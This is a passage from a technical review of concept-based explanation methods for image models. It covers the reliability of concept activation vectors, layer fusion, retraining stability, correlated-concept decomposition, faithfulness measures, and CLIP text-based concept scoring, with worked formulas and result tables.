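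Yet with either kind of reference image, many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and the irregular signs counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The paper concludes that neither set of CAVs gives meaningful scores for these signs. Some of the scores could still be correct, because a CAV from a classifier that is right 60% of the time may point in roughly the right direction. But agreement between layers and with medical knowledge can't establish that they are correct when CAVs this poor produce both kinds of agreement.

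Some possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture, were much easier to recognise, with accuracies of 80–90%. The ruler's scores still conflicted, showing a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at a later layer. The two classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, too little to show which layer to trust. The paper recommends fitting CAVs at several layers, checking the cosines and plotting the spatial norms. These checks can expose a bad CAV, but a CAV that passes them may still be bad.

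### Making the layers agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat disagreement between layers as an error to remove. They fuse the CAVs from all layers into one in three steps:

1. For each layer, an autoencoder learns to compress CAVs to a common length and expand them again.
2. A second network pulls together the compressed CAVs of the same concept from different layers, and pushes them away from CAVs fitted to random images.
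3. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer, combines them into a single vector.

The autoencoders then expand this vector into a CAV for every layer, and the analyst computes TCAV scores as usual. Training in the last step minimises

$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{Var}(T_1, \dots, T_L) + \lambda_2 (1 - \cos),$$

where $T_1,\dots,T_L$ are the scores at the $L$ layers and the cosine compares the fused CAV with the layer's own aligned CAV. The weight on the variance is three times the weight on the cosine. These are the results for zebras:

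| Network | Concept | Mean score, before → after | SD across layers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | Striped | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.185 → 0.042 |
| GoogleNet | Zigzagged | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.232 → 0.027 |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.073 → 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.051 → 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.145 → 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.095 → 0.031 |

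The training directly minimises the spread of the scores, so the smaller spread is not evidence that the scores are right. A method that returned 0.5 for every concept at every layer would have no spread. The cosine terms are meant to prevent this, and without them the scores did collapse to about 0.5. He et al. regard "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras and want its score to be low. Its score is well below that of "striped" in GoogleNet, but level with it in ResNet50V2 and slightly above it in MobileNetV2. By their own standard, the method therefore gives a stable wrong answer in two of the three networks.

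Their attack experiment is better evidence for fusion. They altered the "dotted" images to resemble "striped" ones at a single layer of GoogleNet. The ordinary score for "dotted" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Fusion can dilute an error at one layer, but if most of the striped images also show grass, the grass can affect the CAVs at every layer and therefore the fused CAV too.

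Aslam and colleagues have a simpler proposal, which is to compute the score at the penultimate layer and let it stand in for the few layers before it. Everything after the penultimate layer is linear, so a CAV needs only one dot product per class there, and its effect on the class score is the same for large steps as for tiny ones. To test the substitution, they compared the two layers' scores, $T_{c}$ and $T'_{c}$, for each of $m$ combinations of concept and class:

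$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} |T_c - T'_c| .$$

An agreement of 1 means identical scores. If both layers gave scores of 0 or 1 by coin toss, the agreement would be about 0.5. These are their results for ResNet50, from the layer nearest the output to the one furthest from it:

| Layer | Faces, difference of means | Skin lesions, difference of means | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, SVM |
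|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| layer4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| layer4.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| layer3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| layer3.4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Agreement is evidence only if a wrong answer could have led to disagreement. Nobody trained these layers to agree, so their high agreement on faces and skin lesions is informative, at least about whether one layer can replace another. The substitution fails on ImageNet, where an agreement of 0.24 means that the two layers' answers were mostly opposite.

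For such cases, Aslam and colleagues recommend an SVM because its scores agree more closely. But an analyst who picks the method with the most agreement will find agreement, which is again the problem of agreement by design. The SVM was also the method whose directions were further from the known ones in the tests by Pahde and colleagues.

### Retraining the network

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) asked whether an explanation stays the same when the network is trained again. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The data came from 84 recordings of about a day each. In new patients, the network distinguished well between windows with and without atrial fibrillation, with an area under the curve of 0.976, where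 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

At three depths, they tested three concepts: irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. For each combination, they fitted 200 CAVs on fresh subsamples and compared their scores with those of CAVs fitted on randomly labelled windows. Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for it might only detect the diagnosis. To rule this out, they refitted all the CAVs on windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance, one reversed, one lost significance and one gained it.

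Then they trained four more copies of the network, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis. The table shows how many of the five networks had each result.

| Concept | Depth | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |
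| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |

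Jennah and colleagues count three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. They require a replication to be significant in all five networks, but the original network's result was not significant in the third replication. By that rule, two combinations replicated and three were inconclusive. The four reversals are more secure, because each had at least two retrained networks that significantly contradicted the original, and two of the reversals had three.

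For the distance to a rhythm change, the original network's result at the final depth was highly significant with and without controlling for the diagnosis. Two of the four retrained networks gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The 200 CAVs for each network couldn't have shown this disagreement, because each set describes only one network.

When a score reverses between networks, both scores may be correct, because networks with the same architecture can learn to treat a concept differently. A hospital auditing the one network it uses needs that network's score, while a researcher studying how such networks detect atrial fibrillation needs scores from several. Some reversals may involve tiny effects, since with 200 CAVs even a small difference can be statistically significant.

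The study covers one small architecture, one dataset, three concepts and five training runs, so it shows that reversals happen but not how often to expect them elsewhere. But Rahman and colleagues found similar evidence in skin-cancer classifiers, where concept rankings differed considerably between networks with different random seeds.

### Accurate classifiers that miss the concept

In the earlier test by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, classifiers trained on false positives recognised objects almost as well as ordinary classifiers did. The researchers also tested directly how much CAVs depend on the background, by cutting objects out of the test images and placing them on random backgrounds that didn't contain those objects. Besides the usual methods, they tried CAVs trained on object outlines, which learn to predict where the object is in the image.

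| Method | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Trained on outlines | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Trained on outlines, same weight at every position | 73% | 61% | 23% |

The last column gives the share of positive evidence for the concept that came from the area the object occupied. The CAV for "building", for example, often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

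Accuracies of 54–55% are close to guessing, but part of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of the test images. Pasted objects look unnatural, some covered as little as 1% of the original image, and even the best method reached only 61%. Comparing methods on the same images is more informative. Logistic regression lost 28 percentage points and the CAVs trained on outlines lost four, which suggests that most of the usual CAVs' accuracy came from backgrounds.

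These tests also expose a weakness of the difference of means. Its accuracy barely improved with more training images, whereas that of logistic regression did. If 99 of 100 concept images contain the same companion object, the one exception hardly changes the mean, but a classifier can learn from it. Suppose that a companion appears in 90% of the concept images and 10% of the reference images. Its signal $\gamma$ is as long as the concept signal $\delta$ and perpendicular to it, with a squared length ten times the noise variance in any direction. With unlimited images, the difference of means settles at $\delta + 0.8\gamma$, which is 39° from the concept. LDA treats the companion's variation within each set as noise and settles at

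$$\delta + \frac{0.8}{1 + 0.09 \times 10}\,\gamma = \delta + 0.42\,\gamma,$$

which is 23° away. (The 0.09 is the variance of a feature that is present 90% or 10% of the time.) The difference of means copes better with correlated noise that has nothing to do with the concept, and a classifier with enough images can cope better with companions. Neither method removes the companion entirely.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a test with a more predictable answer, computing TCAV scores for "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time and of most other classes about half the time. Scores near 1 for every breed were unlikely, since a higher probability for one breed leaves less for the others. The result was encouraging because the CAVs evidently contained some of the concept, even if they also contained much else.

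### Separating correlated concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that testing one concept at a time causes the problem. If a brain-scan model relies on a person's sex, and income correlates with sex in the test data, income will also appear "important" when tested alone. Their method analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome, such as the diagnosis. It finds the combinations of these variables that vary most closely with the layer's activations, and assigns each variable a share of the layer's variance. When two variables explain some of the same variance, the method assigns that part to the stronger one. It reports the unexplained variance as a separate share.

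Suppose that sex and income are both scaled to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. If a unit responds only to sex, income on its own still predicts $0.5^2 = 25\%$ of the unit's variance. ICON correctly assigns all the variance to sex and none to income. If the unit's activation is instead sex plus 0.8 times income, ICON assigns 80% to sex and 20% to income, although their contributions are nearly equal. If the shared variance went to income, sex would get 31% and income 69%. The split between overlapping concepts is therefore a convention designed to avoid false alarms, and it can understate a concept that the network uses.

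Rane and colleagues could check for false alarms in skin-cancer networks because they had inserted the artifacts themselves. One network was trained without any images of an artificial microscope lens, so the correct importance of the lens was zero. They tested this network on images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the score of an ordinary linear classifier rose to as much as 12% of the total for nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. When they trained networks on melanoma images with the lens, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43% as the lens became more common in training.

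Another test of ICON used a simulation with known causes, in which 85 of 100 concepts had no influence on the network. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON's error at two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative at each. This comparison favours ICON somewhat, because the simulation defined true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which ICON estimates and TCAV doesn't. At the output, where explaining variance means explaining the prediction, a standard regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15.

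Two brain-scan studies included independent checks. ICON attributed a network's predictions of binge drinking mainly to sex. When the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a network that predicts age, a linear classifier ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, while ICON gave it almost no weight. A statistical test that controlled for age and seven other concepts found no significant link between employment status and the prediction.

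ICON still relies only on observed activations and assumes that concepts are linear. A concept can also explain much of the variance in an internal layer without affecting the output, so Rane and colleagues recommend tracking its share of the variance across layers and confirming important findings with an intervention or a similar test.

### Checking the measures of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it represents what the model actually computes. Many researchers test this by deleting the supposedly important concepts and checking whether the prediction gets worse. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that deletion can create activations that no real image produces, where the network's behaviour is little evidence of how it normally works. They instead try to rebuild the output from the explanation, using a measure called SURF.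 For each class, SURF multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its stated importance, adds up the products and compares the total with the model's own score.

They compare all the classes, not just the predicted one. Suppose that the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both choose the same class, but the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05\right) = 0.30,$$

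so 30% of the probability is on the wrong classes.

Before using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja checked that it could detect a bad explanation. They started with a perfect one, made from the weights of the network's last layer. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862 when they replaced the importances with random numbers, and to 0.883 when they replaced the concepts as well. An older measure still gave a perfect result with random importances, because it doesn't take importances into account. Under another measure, the perfect explanation matched the model's predicted class for 9% of images, and the completely random one for 98%.

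They then tested seven methods that find their own concepts instead of learning them from labelled examples. These are the results for a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same predicted class as the model | Probability on the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
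| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

The four best methods nearly always predicted the same class as the model, but even the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector with a few active features, assigned a fifth of the probability to different classes than the model did. SURF requires concepts to be combined in a simple sum, on the grounds that people can't follow anything more complicated, so it penalises methods that combine them in other ways. It also works only at the final layer.

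An analyst can apply the same randomisation check to TCAV, although SURF doesn't cover it and TCAV scores aren't meant to reproduce the model's output. This involves replacing a growing share of the concept images with random ones, refitting the CAV each time and checking how the TCAV score changes. If the score stays at 0.95 when all the images are random, it doesn't depend on the concept. A score that moves towards the random level passes the check, but it may still depend on the grass in the original images.

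## How do similarity-based methods avoid training a concept direction?

Most of the errors described so far come from example images. With a model like CLIP, the analyst can use text instead, scoring an image for stripes by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of "striped". The text embedding does not vary between runs, though it can still misrepresent the concept.

### Scoring an image with a phrase

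*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic method. The analyst writes several captions that mention the concept, embeds each one and averages the embeddings into a vector $t$. If $e(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of image $x$, the strength of the concept in that image is $\cos(e(x), t)$.

Suppose a zebra photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "striped", which means little until we compare it with other scores. Mangal and colleagues compare phrases for the same image. In a picture classified as a truck, "wheels" should score higher than "ears". They count an image as having a concept if that concept scores higher than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, compare images for the same phrase. When they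 search a collection for a concept, they keep images whose similarity to the phrase is, for example, at least three standard deviations above the average. If the average photograph scores 0.20 for "striped" with a standard deviation of 0.02, the cutoff is 0.26 and the search keeps the zebra photograph.

Comparing phrases for one image and comparing images for one phrase can give different results. Some phrases are fairly close to almost every photograph, so they rank first too often when phrases are compared. Comparing images corrects for this because it measures each image against the phrase's own average.

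### From a score to a contribution

CLIP classifies an image by its similarity to class names, so a concept can be linked to a prediction through the name of the class. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, do this in a method called EZPC. They multiply the image's score for each concept by the class name's score for the same concept and add up the products:

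$$\text{class score} = \sum_{j} \big(e(x)\cdot a_j\big)\big(t_k\cdot a_j\big),$$

where $t_k$ is the embedding of the class name and $a_j$ is the vector for concept $j$. Each product is that concept's contribution. Here is a made-up example for a photograph of an empty beach:

| Concept | Image | "Sea" | "Desert" | Contribution to "sea" | Contribution to "desert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.238 | 0.168 |
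| Sand | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Hammock | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| Total | | | | 0.563 | 0.498 |

"Sea" wins by 0.065, and waves account for more than all of that margin. Moayeri and colleagues divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions, which here gives "hammock" 27% of the score for "sea", even though the beach is empty. If the average photograph also scores 0.20 for "hammock", this one provides no evidence of a hammock, and the contribution comes almost entirely from the association between the words "sea" and "hammock". Ozdemir and colleagues found that "a hammock" and "a paddleboard" were among the top concepts for pictures of the sea that showed neither. Subtracting each phrase's average from the image's score before calculating the contributions would help. If all three averages are 0.20, the hammock's contribution drops to zero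 and "sea" still wins, by 0.103 to 0.088.

Contributions that add up to the class score also don't prove that the concepts have the right names. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the concept vectors, the class score is $e(x)^\top A A^\top t_k$. Now rotate the concept axes with any rotation matrix $R$. Since

$$(AR)(AR)^\top = A R R^\top A^\top = A A^\top,$$

every prediction stays the same while the individual contributions change. Only the link between each column and its phrase determines which concept gets the credit. Ozdemir and colleagues start with the text embeddings of the phrases and then train $A$ to reproduce CLIP's predictions, with a penalty for moving away from the phrases. When they gave the predictions 100 times as much weight, accuracy on a set of 100 ImageNet classes rose from 0.682 to 0.692, almost CLIP's own 0.693, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top contributions.

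There is some evidence that the scores respond to the right part of an image. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, the score for "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for "a red face". The test covered only one species and two concepts, and it didn't check whether the prediction would change without the blue body.

### Similarity to example images

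An analyst could also score an image by its average similarity to striped photographs minus its average similarity to random ones. This seems to avoid a CAV, since it fits nothing. In fact, it uses the difference of means. The dot product distributes over sums, so

$$h(x)\cdot v = h(x)\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i} h(x_i) - \frac1N\sum_{j} h(z_j)\Big) = \frac1n\sum_{i} h(x)\cdot h(x_i) - \frac1N\sum_{j} h(x)\cdot h(z_j).$$

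If all the embeddings have length one, the dot products on the right are cosines. Zebra A from the two-unit example, with activation $(1,3)$, has dot products of 4 and 12 with the striped images and 11 and 7 with the first two reference images. The averages are 8 and 9, a difference of −1, and its dot product with the CAV $(2,-1)$ is also −1. (This measures how striped the image looks at the layer. For the concept sensitivity, the gradient takes the place of $h(x)$, and the identity still holds.)

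Similarity to example images therefore has the same sampling error as the CAV. Suppose that a photograph's similarities to striped images have a standard deviation of 0.05, and its similarities to random images one of 0.08. With 50 images in each set, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2/50 + 0.08^2/50} = 0.013.$$

A score of 0.03 could easily have been 0.01 or 0.05 with other photographs.

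A text phrase removes this error because it requires no sample of examples. The phrase vector depends on CLIP's training data, but everyone who uses the same phrase and the same version of CLIP gets the same vector. That agreement doesn't show that the phrase captures the concept. The remaining errors come from the wording, the separation between CLIP's image and text vectors, and gaps in what CLIP has learned.

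### Wording

*Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a CLIP-style model averaged 42.1% accuracy on three collections of food, bird and flower pictures with ordinary "photo" templates, but 3.3% with templates such as "bird pics" or "birding" before the class name. Smaller changes in wording can also affect the result. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) used six phrasings to select a region of an image by CLIP similarity, and phrasings with the same meaning often selected different regions. Many regions with a high average similarity had scores that varied a lot between phrasings, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the result would stay the same after rewording.

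The usual way to reduce sensitivity to prompt wording is to average over templates. Moayeri and colleagues use seven, including "a bad photo of the" and "art of the". Averaging reduces the effect of any single template, but all seven contain the same concept word, so it can't show how the scores would change if "banded" replaced "striped". An analyst can try several synonyms and report the range of scores, but this range isn't a confidence interval because the synonyms aren't a random sample.

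*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that CLIP seems to match longer phrases word by word. Adding a word that didn't fit the image barely changed the score, so a plain brown horse may score nearly as high for "striped horse" as for "horse". Moayeri and colleagues report that CLIP's text encoder also often ignores negation. They get better results by splitting a search for "a dog on the beach at sunset" into three concepts, each with its own threshold, and by requiring a low similarity for anything that should be absent.

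### The gap between images and text

CLIP places images and text in different regions of a shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Researchers disagree about the cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes explanations based on the random starting weights, the training objective, and training that gets stuck before the two regions meet.

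A short calculation shows how the gap affects a concept score. Write the image embedding as the average image embedding plus a deviation, $e = m_I + p$, and the phrase embedding as $t = m_T + q$. Then

$$e\cdot t = m_I\cdot m_T + p\cdot m_T + m_I\cdot q + p\cdot q.$$

Only $p\cdot q$ reflects the match between this image and this phrase. The term $m_I\cdot q$ raises the scores of some phrases for every image, which distorts comparisons between phrases. The term $p\cdot m_T$ raises the scores of some images for every phrase, which distorts comparisons between images.

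Subtracting a neutral phrase removes part of the problem. The score $e\cdot(t_{\text{striped}} - t_{\text{object}})$ no longer contains $m_T$, and what is left of $m_I$ is the same for every image. Ranking images by this difference therefore depends only on the match. Subtracting the average text embedding has the same effect on comparisons between images, and subtracting the average image embedding as well leaves $p\cdot q$ alone. (All of this is exact for dot products. Cosines also change when the subtraction changes the length of a vector.)

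Pushing the two regions together is a riskier correction. Adding the same vector $s$ to every image embedding changes the score of class $k$ by $s\cdot t_k$, which favours the same classes for every image. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the averages of the image and text embeddings closer together on ten datasets. The gap shrank steadily, but accuracy eventually fell. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) argues that the effect of changing the gap depends on how the embeddings are used. A correction can also fail to carry over to new images. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), shifting the averages did not close the gap on a second dataset, and only a correction based on concepts still did.

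### Concepts that CLIP represents poorly

Rewording the phrase doesn't help if CLIP hasn't learned the concept. Moayeri and colleagues tested phrase vectors for 28 labelled attributes on features from a ResNet-50 that they had mapped into CLIP's space. On average, an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it 80% of the time. Phrases for parts of objects were the most reliable, and those for colours were the least. Handwritten digits were hard for CLIP itself, and most other networks mapped into its space did barely better than guessing on them.

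Associations in the training data can also give a phrase the wrong meaning. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) looked for the strongest concepts in ImageNet classes. "Tokyo" ranked first for rickshaws, and "casio g" scored high for cassette players and oscilloscopes as well as digital watches. The error resembles a CAV for "bed" that also encodes dogs, except that the analyst can't fix it by choosing better photographs.

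### Networks other than CLIP

A phrase vector lives in CLIP's space, while most networks that need explaining have their own. Text-to-Concept, the method of Moayeri and colleagues, connects the two with a linear map. They pass the same unlabelled images through both networks and choose the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \big\|W^\top h(x) + b - e(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The map is fitted once, and each new concept then needs only a phrase. With this map, vision transformers trained without labels could sort images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only the category names.

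The method still produces a direction in the original network. Expanding the score gives

$$\big(W^\top h(x) + b\big)\cdot t = h(x)\cdot (Wt) + b\cdot t,$$

so $Wt$ acts as a CAV made from a phrase. Its sampling error comes from the images used to fit $W$, and all concepts share it. These images need no labels, so the analyst can use a great many. In tests that mapped other networks onto one another, about a fifth of ImageNet, roughly 250,000 images, was enough.

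A high score from Text-to-Concept shows that the concept can be read from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, examine whether the network uses it with CounTEX, which changes the activations and runs them through the rest of the network.

CounTEX was motivated by the instability of CAVs. The CounTEX paper compared CAVs for "stripe" from two random samples of 30 images and found a cosine of 0.73 between them. The resulting rankings of concepts by importance also agreed poorly. If these CAVs behave like differences of means, the earlier formula suggests that about 100 images per set would raise the cosine to 0.9, so the instability is partly due to sample size. CounTEX avoids this problem by subtracting the text embedding of "A photo of object" from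 that of "A photo of stripe object".

To explain a prediction, CounTEX maps the image's activations into CLIP's space, adds a weighted mixture of these text directions and maps the result back. It adjusts the weights until the network predicts a chosen target class, while keeping the change small and using few concepts, and the final weights serve as the explanation. In one example, a CLIP-based classifier had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and the largest changes were more "water" and less "field". When the researchers edited water into the background, the classifier identified the animal correctly.

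CounTEX uses small neural networks instead of matrices to map into CLIP's space and back. For ResNet-50, the error of the map into CLIP's space was 0.39 with 10 training images per class, 0.26 with 50 and 0.22 with all of ImageNet. For comparison, two different images of the same class are 0.68 apart on the same scale. The map's accuracy therefore still depends on the number of images, though they don't need to be labelled.

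Kim, Oh and colleagues also reworded their templates, for example by replacing "containing" with "having", and the explanations barely changed. They contrast this with CAVs learned from different images, which diverge. The comparison favors text, because they kept the concept words and changed only the words around them. Subtracting the neutral phrase probably also helped keep the explanations stable, because it cancels whatever a template adds to both phrases.

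*CE-FAM* (2025) similarly trains a map from a classifier's activations to CLIP's image embeddings. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, manage without a map or any access to the network's internals. Their method has four steps:

1. Embed the concept phrase, subtract the average embedding of a large set of words, and adjust the concept vectors so that they are perpendicular to each other.
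2. Find the 50 images in an unlabelled collection that are most similar to the result.
3. Hide the patches of each image that match the concept best, usually about 7% of them.
4. Measure how much the network's output changes.

This method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for image captioning as well as classification. Across ten captioning models, hiding a tie made the captions markedly less male in nine, and hiding a cake made them less female in seven. The method directly tests what the network uses, but the patch with the tie may also contain a collar. Lighting and other diffuse concepts can't be hidden, and the 50 images depend on the collection. Tokas and colleagues also found that the corrections in the first step can add noise with some vision-language models.

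### Breaking an embedding into concepts

Scoring phrases one at a time counts the same concept again for each synonym. SpLiCE, an earlier method that several recent papers use as a baseline, instead approximates an image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors. It finds new weights for every image by minimising the approximation error plus a penalty on large weights. The modality gap limits the accuracy of this approximation, since image embeddings lie in a different region from text vectors, which can't fully reproduce them.

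GRACE, a method by Peirone and colleagues, relaxes the goal so that the rebuilt embeddings only have to preserve the similarities between images, with each one closer to its own original than to any other image's. It starts with the cosines between the image and phrase vectors, trains a small network to reduce the weights of irrelevant concepts, and rotates the phrase vectors towards the images. When the rebuilt embeddings replaced the originals on ImageNet, 60% of CLIP's predictions stayed the same, compared with 51% for SpLiCE. The other 40% changed, so the concept weights can't fully explain the original model.

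Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. CCA takes paired data, here images and their texts, and finds a direction in each space such that the positions of the pairs along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The solution follows from the covariance matrices in one calculation. With $\Sigma_I$ and $\Sigma_T$ for the covariances of the image and text embeddings and $\Sigma_{IT}$ for the covariance between them, the directions come from the singular value decomposition of

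$$\Sigma_I^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{IT}\,\Sigma_T^{-1/2}.$$

To name these directions, Gordon and colleagues compute the average image embedding of each labelled class and match every direction to one class so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They then describe a new image as a sparse weighted sum of the named directions.

The approach is training-free in the sense that it needs no gradual optimisation of a network. But it estimates covariances from a sample and, like a CAV, needs labelled images, which it uses to compute class averages. With 500 ImageNet classes as concepts, the rebuilt embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, compared with 0.58 for SpLiCE. Removing a concept lowered the probability of its class by 0.87, compared with 0.20 for SpLiCE.

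The descriptions are much less concise than SpLiCE's, though. The ten largest concepts accounted for 30% of the total squared weight, compared with 89% for SpLiCE. Accuracy was best when about half of the concepts were active, or about 250, which is too many for a person to read as an explanation. The test also doesn't show how well the method would handle parts and textures, because the concepts were the classes themselves.

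### Visual Concept Ranking

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP only to label images, and then learns CAVs in the model being explained, a multimodal model that answers questions about images in text. For each of about 20,000 English words and medical terms, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) computes the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the word and every image. It then fits a ridge regression that predicts these cosines from the multimodal model's activations, and the regression weights are the CAV. Finally, it averages the concept sensitivity over the images, using the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" as the score.

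That looks like 20,000 separate fits, but it amounts to one. Let the rows of $H$ be the model's activations and the rows of $E$ the CLIP image embeddings, all scaled to length one. The labels for a word with embedding $t$ are $Et$, so its regression weights are

$$(H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top E\,t = Mt,$$

where $M$ is the same matrix for every word. VCR therefore fits a linear map between the two models, as Text-to-Concept does, and multiplies it by each phrase. The difference is that VCR typically uses a few hundred images for thousands of activations, so sampling error returns. Any error in $M$ affects all the words at once.

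Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on simple synthetic pictures, where they could control what a model learned. Across eight pairs of features, such as red and green, VCR's scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effect of changing the feature. The two position pairs, left or right and top or bottom, showed no significant positive correlation. The expected names also didn't work for two other pairs, so the researchers used "loops" for empty shapes and "bars" for striped ones. This improves the results but requires knowing what to look for.

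A harder test used a feature that counted against an answer during training but tended to occur with that answer in the test images. VCR got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of 60 cases. Correlating CLIP's labels with the model's answers got it right in only 18%, because the correlation reflected what occurred together in the test images rather than how the model used the feature.

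The main medical application was skin cancer. One version of the model OpenFlamingo became better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin, and worse on light skin, when the prompt included worked examples. VCR ranked "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots under the skin) highly in every setting except light skin with examples. The images that scored highest for these words showed blue and purple ink instead, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. To test whether ink affected the model's predictions, the researchers drew ink dots on generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of cancer in every setting except light skin with examples, as VCR had predicted.

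In a larger version of the model, words such as "collar", "neck" and "hair" counted against cancer. When the researchers compared lesions on different generated backgrounds, the model gave lower probabilities of cancer for the face, neck and scalp than for plain skin, which could lead to missed cancers in those places. For chest X-rays, "wiring" was a top concept for telling normal from abnormal images, and it matched pacemaker wires and monitoring leads.

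These checks are much better evidence than VCR's own significance test. VCR resamples the images, repeats the analysis and applies a t-test to the resulting scores, with a strict correction for the number of words. But this treats extra bootstrap rounds as new data, so a concept whose score is only one standard error from zero would have a $t$ of about 10 after 100 rounds, enough to pass even with 20,000 words. VCR is best used to find candidate concepts, whose names also need to be checked against the images.

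### What each method still trains

"No concept training" can mean several things, so the table sorts the methods by what they fit and what data they need beyond a pretrained vision-language model and a list of phrases.

| Method | What it fits | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase similarity in CLIP | Nothing | None |
| Hide and Seek | Nothing | Unlabelled images |
| SpLiCE | Weights for each explained image | None |
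| Text-to-Concept | One linear map for all concepts | Unlabelled images |
| CounTEX | Two maps for all concepts, and weights for each explained image | Unlabelled images |
| VCR | One regression per concept, equivalent to a shared map | Unlabelled images |
| EZPC | All concept vectors together | Images and class names |
| GRACE | A filter for concepts and a shared rotation | Images or videos with category labels |
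| SCoCCA | All concept directions together, and weights for each explained image | Image–text pairs and class labels |

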